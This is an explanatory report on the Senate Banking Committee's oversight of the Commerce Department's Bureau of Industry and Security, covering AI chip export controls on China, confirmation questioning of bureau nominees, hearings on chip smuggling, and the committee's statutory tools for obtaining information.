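# How the Senate Banking Committee Oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security

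## The bureau, the committee and its powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. It also issues licenses for controlled exports. Since 2022 its most contested work has been the effort to keep the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence, above all Nvidia's, from China. The Senate must confirm the head of BIS, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Alan Estevez held the post from 2022 to January 2025, and Jeffrey Kessler has held it since March 2025.

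The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, known as the Senate Banking Committee, oversees BIS in the Senate. Its members vet and question the bureau's leaders and can demand records. They also draft the law that BIS applies, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

### What BIS does with a chip

Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia orders 1,000 chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200 from a US company. The operator is young, its ownership is unclear, and it plans to rent computing time to a Chinese AI developer.

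Long before the order, BIS writes the rule that sets which chips are controlled and which destinations need an export license, meaning government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. It chooses the chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list of destinations on November 19, 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a buyer or country without authorization. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

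The exporter then has to find out who owns the operator. If the parent company is Chinese, the sale has needed a license since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary is located. Some companies had come to doubt this, but BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of May 31, 2026, which the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the doubt concerned Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia, as in the imagined case.

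Whether an exporter needs a license also depends on the data center operator's customers. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could lawfully rent chips that it could not lawfully buy, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling remote computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that history. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will supply more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. At 21,000 TPP a chip, the ceiling BIS uses for the H200 class, about 570 chips would reach that threshold. An H200 has a somewhat lower TPP, but the whole order of 1,000 would still be well over the threshold.

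If the company applies for a license, BIS and other reviewing agencies decide whether to grant it. BIS may inspect the site before issuing the license and check after delivery that the chips are where they should be. If an inspector finds empty racks a year later, the U.S. Code lets BIS demand the exporter's books, subpoena witnesses, seize goods, stop further shipments with a temporary denial order and make arrests. BIS can also put the operator on its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that may receive specified U.S. goods and technology only under license.

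The intermediary is the weak point because much of the exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows about the operator's owners and customers. An operator that intends to divert the chips has good reason to hide both.

### The chip rules since 2022

BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them on October 7, 2022. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, describes the revision as keeping the China-wide license requirement while closing loopholes. The revision extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

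In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights (the learned numerical values) of some AI models. Most duties under the rule were to begin on May 15, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the text stayed in the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes a lack of clarity about which parts still applied.

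The administration set policy on direct sales to China separately. In April 2025 it restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. It announced a reversal in July, which Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025) describes as part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government.

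BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation on January 15, 2026. It moved applications for H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that US customers will face no delay, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US volume, and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips. The conditions BIS listed in the rule's preamble do not include the 25 percent charge.

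Officials then approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). However, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending October 25. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

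After the rule of November 19, 2026, the position in early December is this:

- For China itself, BIS reviews H200-class and weaker chips case by case if the exporter meets the January conditions. It presumes denial for anything stronger.
- Chinese-owned companies outside China need a license wherever they are, and BIS presumes denial.
- Chips for the five countries with a high diversion risk need a license. So do chips for several other groups of countries, for which the November rule restored older requirements.
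- Data centers that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes both the drafting and the direction of the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. This is unusual, and it complicates oversight because the official whom the committee confirms and questions may not have made the decision.

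### Why a banking committee has this job

Rule XXV of the *Standing Rules of the Senate* divides subjects among the standing committees and assigns "Export controls" to the Banking Committee (item 6 on its list). Congress confirmed this arrangement in ECRA, which requires the president to notify Senate Banking and its House counterpart, the Committee on Foreign Affairs, in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and to explain its purpose. The provision sets no waiting period and gives neither committee a veto.

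ECRA also makes the committee more important by exempting BIS's work under the act, with narrow exceptions, from the general federal law on public comment and judicial review of agency action. BIS relied on that exemption when it issued the H200 rule without first asking for comments. People who object to a chip rule therefore have less recourse to the courts than they would against most agencies, and more reason to go to Congress.

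Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the committee from 2021 to January 2025. The ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party, was Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania until January 2023 and then Tim Scott of South Carolina, both Republicans. Scott became chair in January 2025, with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as ranking member. The committee has 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, so Warren needs two Republicans to win any vote that requires a majority of all members.

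### The committee's tools

The committee's oversight of an official begins with confirmation, the only time the official needs something from the senators. Under the committee's rules, which Scott had printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a nominee fills in a questionnaire, normally waits at least five days for a hearing and testifies under oath. The committee then votes on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. No member can defeat a nominee alone. Any senator can place a hold, a refusal to let the nomination pass quickly by unanimous consent, but the majority can overcome it by using floor time. A nominee who dodges questions risks only losing votes, and the committee cannot remove an Under Secretary after the Senate has confirmed them.

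The committee's other tools follow, roughly from weakest to strongest. The chair decides when to hold hearings and on what subjects, and the ranking member cannot schedule one alone. Officials are usually invited to testify and can decline without legal penalty. Each senator gets five minutes at a time, which leaves little room to pursue an evasive answer on a technical subject. A formal investigation requires authorization from the Senate, the full committee, or the chair and ranking member together.

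Any member can send a witness questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Members have at most seven days after the hearing to submit them, and the witness has 45 days from the hearing to reply. For nominees, the chair sets the deadlines in consultation with the ranking member. The rules set no penalty for a late or empty reply.

ECRA also lets the ranking minority member request information without the majority's permission. Information that the government obtains under the export control laws, including license applications, "shall be made available" to a committee with jurisdiction "upon the request of the chairman or ranking minority member." The statute also provides that nothing in the section authorizes withholding information from Congress. On paper, this right to information is strong because license files are otherwise confidential.

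The provision gives a ranking member no way to enforce her request. It sets no deadline, so any due date in her letter is her own choice. It also sets no penalty and does not let her go to court, although the same section lets BIS do so when a company defies one of the bureau's subpoenas. She cannot freely publish what she receives, because only the full committee can release confidential material, and only after finding that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. The provision's scope is also open to dispute, since the words "information obtained" clearly cover what exporters file but less clearly cover the bureau's internal reasoning.

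Still, requests can produce some information. Warren and Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs, invoked the provision in December 2025 over the H200 decision. They reported in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* that they had "finally received" information about the first license approval.

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. The Banking Committee's chair can issue one only with the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote, and the ranking member cannot issue one alone. Some other Senate chairs have more freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows that the Commerce Committee's chair may issue a subpoena if the ranking member does not object within 72 hours. The Banking Committee's rule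 mentions only witnesses, but the Senate's rules let every committee subpoena documents as well.

If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee cannot punish the witness itself. It has to ask the full Senate to act, usually by referring the matter for prosecution as contempt of Congress. The Justice Department, which belongs to the same administration as any Commerce official who refused, then decides whether to prosecute. The civil statute that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas largely excludes executive officials asserting a government privilege. Much of a subpoena's force therefore comes from the pressure it puts on a witness to comply in the first place. For example, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reported that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in December 2026, to be used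 only if he failed to appear.

Legislation is the committee's strongest tool but also its slowest. Any senator can introduce a bill, but a majority of the committee members present must vote to report it. Both chambers must then pass it, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. Unlike a letter, a statute binds BIS, and it can remove the bureau's discretion over a decision entirely, for instance by forbidding licenses for a class of chips.

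Counting letters and hearings is an easy but poor way to judge whether oversight worked. It is more useful to check whether the official answered the question, whether BIS produced the record and whether BIS changed what it did. A reply that arrives on day 45 and describes the bureau's general commitment to enforcement meets the deadline but doesn't answer the question. A partial set of license files delivered months late only partly satisfies a request for records.

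The last test is the hardest to apply, because BIS may change course for reasons unrelated to the committee. In July 2026 Warren used her ECRA right to demand information about a gap in the rules for chip foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). The November rule tightened those rules. But Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Warren's letter may have helped, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did.

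## Vetting the nominees who run the bureau

Nominations leave a better record for judging oversight than most of the committee's work does, because the senators' questions and the nominee's answers are in writing and anyone can later compare them with what the nominee did in office. It is easy to check whether a nominee kept a commitment to report to the committee within 180 days. A promise to review the matter is less useful, since the nominee can keep it without changing anything.

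### Estevez before the chip controls

In July 2021, President Biden nominated Alan Estevez, who had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, to run BIS. The committee questioned him on September 21, more than a year before BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips. He shared the hearing with a second BIS nominee and two Treasury nominees.

The Senate Banking Committee's *These Nominees Are Prepared to Protect U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad* (2021) shows that Sherrod Brown, then the chair, mostly used his opening remarks to introduce the four nominees. He then sent Estevez five written questions, none of them about exports to China. Three were about workforce diversity, one about the chip shortage that was hurting Ohio manufacturers, and one about a report that Congress had required.

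The ranking member, Pat Toomey, sent Alan Estevez 27 questions. In his *Opening Statement*, Toomey (2021) had asked for controls that protect national security "without unduly harming American domestic industry." His main complaint was that ECRA had told BIS in 2018 to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies," but BIS had only asked the public for comments on the foundational ones. In *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez* (2021), Estevez promised to make the work a priority but gave no date. He said he could not explain the delay because he had not worked at the bureau.

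The day before the hearing, Michael McCaul, the lead Republican on House Foreign Affairs, urged senators to get "clear timetables" and transparency about licensing decisions, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on BIS Head Confirmation Hearing*. Toomey did ask for quarterly classified summaries of control decisions. Tim Scott, then a rank-and-file member of the committee, asked to receive data regularly without having to request it. Estevez offered only to respond to both senators' requests.

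Estevez took a firm tone on China. In his *Opening Statement of Alan Estevez* (2021), he said he had worked at the Pentagon to give US forces better weapons than their adversaries, and at BIS he would similarly work to keep critical technology from those adversaries. He told the senators he saw no reason to take the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off the Entity List "unless things change," according to a Bloomberg story that Air Freight News carried. When Toomey asked in writing what would have to change, Estevez named no conditions.

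Two of Estevez's answers look more important now than they did then. He wrote that the United States should act alone when a control serves an important security interest and allies will not join in. He also called the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, an important tool. BIS used that rule in October 2022 to restrict the most powerful AI chips, as he explained that month at CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank. The senators had not asked him about AI chips, but his answers gave them some idea of how he would use his powers.

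### Two holds, and what they bought

The committee sent Estevez's nomination to the full Senate on October 5, 2021, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2021). Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat on the committee, opposed it over gun exports. The Trump administration had moved export licensing for semiautomatic weapons from the State Department to Commerce, which ended Congress's review of those sales. Biden had promised as a candidate to move it back. Menendez asked Estevez whether Biden would do so, how many such weapons Commerce had approved for export, and to which countries. Estevez replied with a history of the transfer and gave no figures.

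Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who did not sit on the committee, then placed a hold. Alper and Freifeld (2021), in *Senator Cotton delays vote on Biden's pick for powerful China job*, reported that he would keep it until Estevez answered a letter of October 14. Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, also signed the letter. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Hagerty Demand that Estevez Confirm Chinese Communist Party Threat* (2021) gives the full text. The two senators told Estevez to begin each answer about a commitment with "Yes" or "No," and asked him, among other things, to:

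- strengthen restrictions on sending chip design software and chipmaking tools to China;
- speed up the lists of emerging and foundational technologies, and brief Congress on them regularly;
- review whether to extend the foreign direct product rule from Huawei to other Chinese companies tied to the military or to human rights abuses.

Republicans asked Estevez for different things. Toomey worried that controls would drive research and production abroad, while Cotton and Hagerty wanted more controls. A nominee can reassure both sides by keeping his answers general.

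The Senate confirmed Estevez on March 31, 2022. Freifeld reported at the time that Cotton had dropped his opposition the previous November, after Estevez said he would "aggressively" police technology exports to China. Menendez held out until the day of the confirmation. He said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her team had "engaged constructively" on his concerns. It makes sense that Raimondo answered him, since a nominee for Under Secretary could not have settled a presidential campaign promise.

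The holds got more attention than the written questions had, but neither senator announced a specific, dated commitment in return. BIS tightened controls on chipmaking equipment a year after Cotton's letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter was the reason. The holds also left BIS without a confirmed head for the first five weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while its officials were helping to organize export restrictions by 33 countries.

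### Kessler's hearing and written answers

Jeffrey Kessler came before the committee from the law firm WilmerHale, having served as an assistant secretary of commerce in the first Trump administration. Elizabeth Warren wrote to him on February 26, 2025, the day before his hearing, and asked him to answer her questions at the hearing and again in writing before the committee voted.

In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, Warren welcomed the new administration's review of export controls but feared that President Trump would trade them away. She wrote that in his first term he had restored the Chinese company ZTE's access to US technology at President Xi Jinping's request, and had ordered BIS to license jet engine sales to a company owned by the Chinese military. She urged Kessler to fight any effort to weaken controls for "short-term deals." She also wanted him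 to keep a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips and to restrict Nvidia's H20.

The hearing gave her little chance to press Kessler, because he appeared with the nominees to run the Council of Economic Advisers, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. At five minutes each, 24 senators have two hours to question four people. Democrats also had a more prominent target in the consumer bureau's nominee. They doubted he could act independently of Elon Musk, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking backs McKernan's nomination for CFPB director* (2025).

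*Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025) says that BIS "must do much more" and needs strong enforcement. It also calls for a "balanced approach" that would not burden American companies with overly complex rules.

Warren eventually submitted 44 written questions. Thirteen dealt with enforcement and chips, and Kessler answered nine of those mainly by promising to review or consider something. He said he would review whether BIS had enough agents abroad and enough technical experts, and whether Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had broken US law by making 7-nanometer chips with US technology. He would also review the risk that Chinese companies could use controlled technology remotely. When Warren asked for a report within 180 days on the tools and resources BIS needed to catch violators, Kessler said he would "welcome the opportunity to consult."

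He did commit to aggressive enforcement and to treating lobbyists the same whether or not they had given money to Trump's campaign. He expressed doubts about the AI Diffusion Rule and said he would look for "more effective, less burdensome" ways to address the problem.

Warren got almost no commitments from Kessler on conflicts of interest. She asked him to stay out of matters involving his former clients and employers for four years, and to take no pay from companies that BIS regulates for four years after leaving. Kessler replied that he would obey the ethics laws, which he had to do anyway, and take advice from the department's lawyers. He reasonably objected to the ban on later pay because BIS "regulates virtually every industry," but he offered no narrower promise.

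The committee advanced all four nominees on March 6, a week after the hearing. The Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committees* (2025) marks Kessler's name with an asterisk, which means he committed to testify when Senate committees ask. The Senate confirmed him on March 13 by a vote of 54 to 45.

### The same questions, four years apart

As ranking members, Toomey and Warren each asked a nominee from the other party's administration nearly the same four questions about Congress's access to information. Because the senators were in similar positions, the two cases make a fair comparison.

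| Question | Estevez to Toomey, 2021 | Kessler to Warren, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Will you answer all my requests fully and on time? | He would "work diligently to respond," consistent with the executive branch's legal obligations. | "Yes, subject to practical constraints." |
| Will your response depend on who is asking? | He gave no yes or no. | "No." |
| Will you and other BIS officials testify or brief us if the chair or ranking member asks? | He repeated his first answer. | He committed himself, but not his colleagues, to answer the committee's "valid requests," subject to practical constraints. |
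| Will you provide license information promptly and comprehensively under ECRA? | He understood that BIS honors proper requests from a chair or ranking member. | He would comply with the statute. |

Kessler gave better answers than Estevez, who avoided a commitment each time, even when Toomey asked for a yes or no. Kessler made a commitment in three of the four cases. On the last question, he promised to comply with ECRA, which adds little because the statute sets no deadline. His exception for "practical constraints" is also large, since he would decide when it applied.

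Estevez and Kessler differed less in office than in their answers as nominees. On November 1, 2022, the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked BIS, then under Estevez, for documents about the new chip controls and the licensing of advanced chips. Three weeks later it received a two-page letter and 13 of the notices that BIS sends to tell individual companies they need a license. It had received nothing more by January 2023, according to the committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023). Under Kessler, Warren invoked her ECRA right over the H200 decision in December 2025 and again over the chip foundry rules in July 2026, which suggests that she, as ranking member, was not getting full and timely answers.

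The senators asked the two men nearly the same question about security and industry's sales. Toomey asked Estevez to commit to consulting industry and, except in extraordinary circumstances, to giving companies a chance to comment on new rules and time to comply. Estevez answered "Yes" to both, though the second commitment allowed for exceptions. When BIS issued the October 2022 chip controls, it put them into effect within two weeks and took comments afterward.

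Warren asked Kessler whether there should be a "balance" between national security and the economic impact on US industry, and how he would strike it. Kessler wrote that controls should be tailored to particular security and foreign policy objectives and should not "unduly burden American innovators." He stated a principle without making a commitment or promising a review, and did not say what he would do if a large sale carried a security risk.

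### What Kessler did in office

That case arose in January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review of H200 sales to China. A supporter could call the new policy tailored because of its conditions, and a critic could say that it put Nvidia's sales first. Kessler's answer is compatible with either view, so the committee could not use it to hold him to a position.

Warren got a clearer answer when she asked more bluntly whether there were any circumstances in which Kessler would consider relaxing controls on a technology like semiconductors "at the behest of President Xi Jinping." He answered "No." Four months after his confirmation, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had offered this in exchange for looser Chinese restrictions on rare earth magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More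 Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025). He also said the H20 was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and comparable to Huawei's best.

Whether this broke Kessler's word depends on how one reads the question. He could say that a trade is not a favor to Xi and that the president made the decision. But Warren had warned of this kind of bargain in her letter, and it happened despite his "No."

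The Entity List shows the same limit, although in this case Kessler did more than he had promised and the president undid it. Warren had asked Kessler to stop listed Chinese companies from buying through new subsidiaries, and he said only that he would review how BIS used the list. The review led BIS to extend the list's restrictions in September 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Within weeks, Trump suspended the change for a year as part of a truce with China. In a November 12 letter, lawmakers protested that earlier presidents had refused to negotiate away national security controls (Office of Senator Wyden, 2025).

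His other promises to review had mixed results:

- **Computing power in the United States.** Warren wanted to keep a requirement that US companies hold half of their computing infrastructure at home. Kessler said he would review the controls, and the administration then abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. In July 2025 Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the committee, asked it to restore the parts that discouraged companies from moving key AI infrastructure abroad, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported.
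- **Remote access.** Kessler had promised only to review BIS's work on this risk and consider further steps. The license requirement came with the rule of November 19, 2026, 20 months after his confirmation. Since BIS's own announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with that rule, it is weak evidence that his review led anywhere.
- **Staff.** In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that his enforcement unit was overburdened and defended a request for $215 million more for BIS, according to Legis1. That at least answers Warren's question about resources, though far later than the 180 days she had proposed.

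### Heid and Peters

Two assistant secretaries work under Kessler. One handles export administration, which covers rules and licenses, and the other handles export enforcement. Trump nominated Landon Heid for the first post and David Peters for the second. The committee questioned Heid on April 10, 2025, and Peters on June 12, and later approved each by 13 votes to 11.

Heid (2025), in *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid*, was often more direct than Kessler had been on the same questions. Asked about balance, he began by saying BIS "is a national security agency." He answered "Yes" when Warren asked for timely and comprehensive license information under ECRA. He also said he would work to keep China from using advanced AI technology remotely, whereas Kessler had offered a review. These answers made a good case for him to Republicans who wanted tighter controls, but they did not win over the committee's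 Democrats.

Warren called Peters "woefully unprepared" because he would not say at his hearing whether the United States needed "robust safeguards" to stop chips sold to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from reaching China (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement*, 2025). In *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025), Peters replied that writing such safeguards was the job of export administration. He was right about the division of labor, but an enforcement chief can surely have a view on whether the rules he enforces are strong enough.

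The majority could point to a different answer from Peters, who wrote "Yes" when Warren asked whether Huawei and SMIC had violated US law with their 7-nanometer chips. Kessler had declined to prejudge that case. Peters's answer was unusually clear for someone about to run enforcement, although he did not promise to bring a case.

The Senate confirmed Peters later in 2025. By then Republicans had changed the chamber's practice so that one vote could confirm a large group of lower-level nominees. The majority now needs much less floor time to overcome a hold like Cotton's, so a senator has less leverage when a nominee's answers are vague.

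## Questioning the bureau about AI chips and smuggling

Once BIS's leaders are in office, senators can question them at hearings and by letter. At a hearing, officials answer on the spot, but senators have little time to follow up. Letters can go into far more detail, but officials can delay answering them.

Under Sherrod Brown, the committee held at least five hearings on export controls between July 2022 and July 2024. Serving BIS officials testified at three of them.

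| Date | BIS officials | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| July 14, 2022 | Alan Estevez, Under Secretary | None |
| February 28, 2023 | None | Three former officials |
| May 31, 2023 | Thea Kendler (rules and licenses), Matthew Axelrod (enforcement) | Two Treasury officials |
| January 18, 2024 | None | Three outside experts |
| July 25, 2024 | Thea Kendler | One official each from Treasury, Defense and another part of Commerce |

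### Estevez before the October 2022 rules

The July 2022 hearing was a good opportunity to ask about AI chips, because Estevez was the only witness and BIS was 12 weeks from issuing its first broad controls on them. But Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and Brown's (2022) opening statement was mostly about the export restrictions on Russia and a pending bill to support American research and manufacturing.

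Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, came closest to the subject when he asked how BIS was keeping advanced technology from the Chinese government. Estevez replied that BIS had cutoffs for the most advanced chips and was completely reviewing them, according to *SBC Hearing on Oversight of the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022), a summary by the securities industry trade group SIFMA. The October controls showed that the review was real, but his answer gave the committee no idea of what the review would produce.

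Estevez said in his written testimony, *Statement of Alan F. Estevez* (2022), that 21 percent of BIS's enforcement investigations at the time involved goods ultimately bound for China. He also responded to Pat Toomey's old complaint that BIS had neglected "foundational" technologies. He wrote that BIS had added 38 controls on emerging technologies since 2018, but would no longer label new controls "emerging" or "foundational" because disagreements over what the terms meant caused delays. His explanation was reasonable, but dropping the labels made it harder for Toomey to check whether BIS had done what he asked.

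One exchange can be traced through to a change in policy. Brown and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked Estevez what more he needed. He said he had the authorities he needed, but that a control on Americans supporting China's military should also cover support for its intelligence and surveillance agencies. Later that year Congress gave BIS wider power over exports to foreign intelligence and security services, and Brown credited the committee's work. BIS proposed rules to use the power on July 25, 2024, the morning of Kendler's second hearing. Estevez may not have been the first to raise the idea, and it took two years to reach even a proposal, but the law and the proposed rules were both in line with what he suggested at the hearing.

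### Hearings without serving officials

In February 2023, when the chip controls were almost five months old, the committee asked three former officials whether the controls and the sanctions on Russia were working. The officials were Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser to Biden; Clay Lowery, a former Treasury official; and Kevin Wolf, who had held Kendler's job at BIS from 2010 to 2017.

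Brown asked Wolf about the limits of export controls. In the Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024), Wolf explains that US allies built their systems in the 1990s to stop the spread of weapons and the means of making them. Most allies therefore lacked the legal authority to restrict commercial technology for broader strategic reasons. The international groups that coordinate controls also let any member veto a change, and Russia belonged to three of the four. Wolf wanted a new group without Russia.

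Bill Hagerty, the Tennessee Republican who had pressed Estevez before his confirmation, asked how BIS should "step it up" against China. Wolf suggested investigating suspect buyers, using the Entity List aggressively and sharing intelligence with allies, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group for domestic producers. Wolf's advice was useful, but he no longer worked at BIS and could not commit the bureau to any action.

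The January 2024 hearing on emerging technology had the same limitation. NTD's *National Security Challenges* (2024) lists the witnesses as Emily Kilcrease of the think tank CNAS, Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University's National Security Institute and Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund. Brown asked whether the government's powers and resources matched the threat from China. Kilcrease said the Commerce Department needed its own analysts so it did not have to rely on what industry told it, and Gorman recommended using AI and data science to track smuggling networks, as Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say* reported.

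Both of BIS's assistant secretaries did appear before the committee in May 2023, between these two hearings. They shared the session with two Treasury officials, and the senators also wanted to discuss foreign investment, fentanyl and illicit finance, according to SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023).

### Kennedy's question about smuggled chips

On July 25, 2024, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked why China could buy Nvidia's best AI chips if the United States prohibited their sale. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that had identified 70 distributors offering them, some of which sold eight-chip servers for about $300,000. He also cited a CNAS figure of about 12,500 chips that had already reached China. Kennedy treated this figure as a count of sales, but it was the median of an estimate.

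Kennedy first questioned Paul Rosen, the Treasury official who screened foreign investment and had no say over chip exports. He then repeatedly asked Kendler whether she had known about the distributors before he brought them up, according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). Kendler said she was aware that smuggling networks form when controls are effective, but she would not discuss the specific report. She said BIS could add such sellers to the Entity List. "But you haven't done it yet," Kennedy replied. She offered to connect him with the enforcement team.

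Kendler was partly the wrong person to ask because she ran rules and licensing, while Axelrod, who did not testify that day, handled smuggling cases. But Kennedy had raised the subject in a July 8 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is ‘Disturbing,’ Senator Says*. The department had more than two weeks to prepare Kendler for the question or offer to send someone who could answer it. Kennedy got an offer of a meeting but no explanation of what BIS was doing about the distributors.

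Other senators asked about different subjects. Tim Scott, then the ranking member, asked about gun export licenses, including $71 million worth that a South Carolina company had lost. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked when the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to make foreign manufacturers of chipmaking tools follow its restrictions on China. Kendler called the rule "a heavy measure" and offered to talk about it later.

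Kendler was more forthcoming when Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether BIS needed new powers. She said broader authority over remote access to data centers would help. Senators therefore heard from BIS itself about the problem of Chinese companies renting chips. The November 2026 rule addressed that problem more than two years later.

The committee also sent written questions after the hearing. Kendler answered hers, but Laura Taylor-Kale, the Defense Department's witness, did not answer Scott's questions in time for the printed record, which the committee published in 2026.

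### Did BIS lack money?

Brown cut Kennedy off to say the smuggling was one reason BIS needed more funds. Kennedy disagreed and said the bureau needed people who talked to each other and knew how to use the internet.

Brown had been arguing for more BIS funding since at least January, when Brown (2024), citing Raimondo, said that the bureau's export control budget was roughly what it had been a decade earlier. Kendler gave a slightly different account, telling Cortez Masto that the budget had "barely kept up with inflation" over the decade, which would mean it had grown in dollars but not in buying power. The figure in her written testimony, $191 million in both fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024, covers too short a period to show which of them was right.

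BIS's workload had grown much faster than its budget. It was processing more than 42,000 license applications a year, up about 60 percent from just under 26,000 in 2013, although Kendler testified that the number had nearly doubled. The value of exports under BIS licenses had more than tripled. BIS had 150 enforcement agents to cover the whole world, and its staff handled licenses and investigations on computer systems that dated from 2006 and 2008.

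Kendler said that replacing those computer systems would cost about $100 million. The Biden administration asked for a 17 percent increase in BIS's budget for fiscal 2025, which she called a down payment. On a base of $191 million, the increase would be about $32 million, less than a third of the cost of replacing the computer systems alone.

The old systems also affected oversight. Kendler told the senators that BIS had trouble answering Congress promptly because it could not make good use of its own data. A slow reply may therefore result from outdated systems, reluctance, or both, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

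Kennedy was right that it costs nothing to read a newspaper, and lack of money doesn't explain why Kendler came unprepared for a question Kennedy had already asked in writing. But after finding a seller online, investigators still have to establish who supplied the chips, who received them and what each party knew, and 150 agents are very few for that work. Kessler later made much the same argument as Brown, and the $215 million increase he defended in July 2026 is larger than the bureau's entire 2024 budget.

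The Banking Committee could not have provided the money itself, because the appropriations committees write the spending bills. Kendler acknowledged this when she asked the Banking Committee's members for their support.

### Chinese companies' units abroad

In 2026 Elizabeth Warren questioned BIS in public statements and letters about gaps in the rules themselves. She and Gregory Meeks had earlier asked about H200 licenses, and their request produced information on the first approval.

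The next dispute was over the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. After the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies doubted that this older requirement still applied. If it did not, a subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips that its Chinese parent could not.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that confirmed the requirement. *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* treated this guidance as an admission that the administration may have let the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies by failing to update its rules. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, is the ranking member of the subcommittee on national security and international trade. The senators called for "clear and comprehensive guidance" and said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick should testify before the committee.

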